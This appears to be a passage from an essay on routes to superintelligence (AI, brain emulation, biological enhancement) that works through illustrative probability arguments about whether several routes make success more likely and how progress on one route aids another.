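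Not everyone interested in amplification prefers enhanced people to machines. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, hoped that amplification would help researchers keep up with events, but he took seriously a friend's objection that human minds are shaped by millions of years of violent evolution, while a machine designed from scratch might not be. These arguments are about which route should come first, but supporters of amplification who ask for a halt to AI evidently expect that AI will come first without one.

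### Do many routes make success more likely?

In his 2010 talk, Vinge called the broad range of projects one of the strongest arguments that superhuman intelligence is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 50 per cent chance of success, emulation 30 per cent and biological enhancement 20 per cent. If the chances are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 28 per cent, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 72 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for AI alone.

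Suppose that all three routes depend on a premise that has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and that the figures above apply only if it is true. The probability of at least one success then falls to 0.9 × 0.72, or about 65 per cent. Adding more routes that depend on the same premise could never raise it above 90 per cent.

A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion objected that "there aren't really many paths, and they are not independent." The routes do share several premises, though not all of them share the same ones:

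- Every route requires that research continues, without a catastrophe or a lasting ban, and that intelligence can exceed the present human level.
- AI and emulation require that a machine can do what a brain does when it thinks. Tools require this too if the machine is to take over most of the thinking.
- AI, emulation and advanced tools all need plentiful computing power. Embryo selection needs far less.
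- Emulation and the most ambitious implants need a detailed understanding of how neurons work together.

A doubtful premise lowers the total less when only some routes need it. If the 90 per cent premise is that a machine can do what a brain does, biological enhancement still has its 20 per cent chance when the premise is false. The total is then 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 67 per cent. Biological enhancement adds little here because it is unlikely to succeed, but it is the only one of the three routes that would still be possible if someone proved that machines can't think.

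The number of routes also depends on who makes the list. Vinge named four in 1993 and four in 2010, but in the later list he replaced the separate entry for biology with "Digital Gaia", a world full of small networked sensors and processors. Splitting one line of research into two entries doesn't make it more likely to succeed.

How much the other routes add depends on how likely AI is to succeed without them. Suppose emulation has a 30 per cent chance of success and biological enhancement has 20. Someone who gives AI a 10 per cent chance should then put the chance that at least one route succeeds at about 50 per cent, while someone who gives AI 90 per cent should put it at 94. The argument was therefore more important in 1993, when AI had achieved much less, and today it matters mainly to people who doubt that AI will work.

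Even they should be careful about what counts as success. A clinic that produced people somewhat more able than von Neumann would have achieved something extraordinary, but not superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. If that is the most biology can do, its 20 per cent shouldn't be added to the figures for the other routes.

### How progress on one route helps another

The connections that make the routes less independent also mean that progress on one can help another, and Eth describes several examples. Faster hardware lets AI researchers test more ideas, and better AI helps engineers design faster hardware. Both help neuroscientists build models of the brain, and what neuroscientists learn is useful for emulation and for AI that borrows some of the brain's principles.

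These links make it less likely that emulation will come first. An AI designer can borrow a general principle from the brain and ignore the rest, while an emulation has to reproduce the details and probably needs more hardware. Bostrom therefore expected work on emulation to lead to brain-inspired AI before anyone completed even a crude emulation. Eth would prefer emulations to come first, so that fast copies of able people could design AI more safely, but he too expects AI would later overtake them.

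AI currently helps the other routes more than they help it. It traces neurons through brain scans and turns signals from brain implants into words. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI built specifically for biotechnology could also speed up human enhancement. Enhanced people could in turn help with AI research, but there aren't any yet.

If AI becomes superhuman at science, it could bring emulation and enhancement much closer. Some of the work would still take time, because machines would have to slice and photograph an entire brain, and enhanced children would have to grow up.

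### What the alternatives add to the case for machines

Suppose a clinic raised a group of people far more intelligent than von Neumann. This would prove that present human ability is not the maximum, which is the third step of the argument for superintelligence. They would probably also speed up AI research. But their brains would still be living tissue, so someone who believes that thought requires living tissue could accept the result and still deny that a machine could match an ordinary person.

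A working emulation of a human brain would show that this belief is wrong, at least about performance. If a computer running a copy of a physicist's brain did physics as well as the physicist, a machine that people had built would be doing what a brain does. Running the emulation faster and copying it could then take it beyond what any one person could do, even if nobody ever improved its design.

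A failed emulation would be much harder to interpret. If a model of a mouse's brain did not behave like a mouse, the researchers might have used the wrong learning rule or missed a type of connection, as happened with the fly's escape pathway. A critic would have to rule out such mistakes before concluding from the failure that machines can't think. AI developers could carry on despite the failure, because their machines don't have to work the way a brain does.
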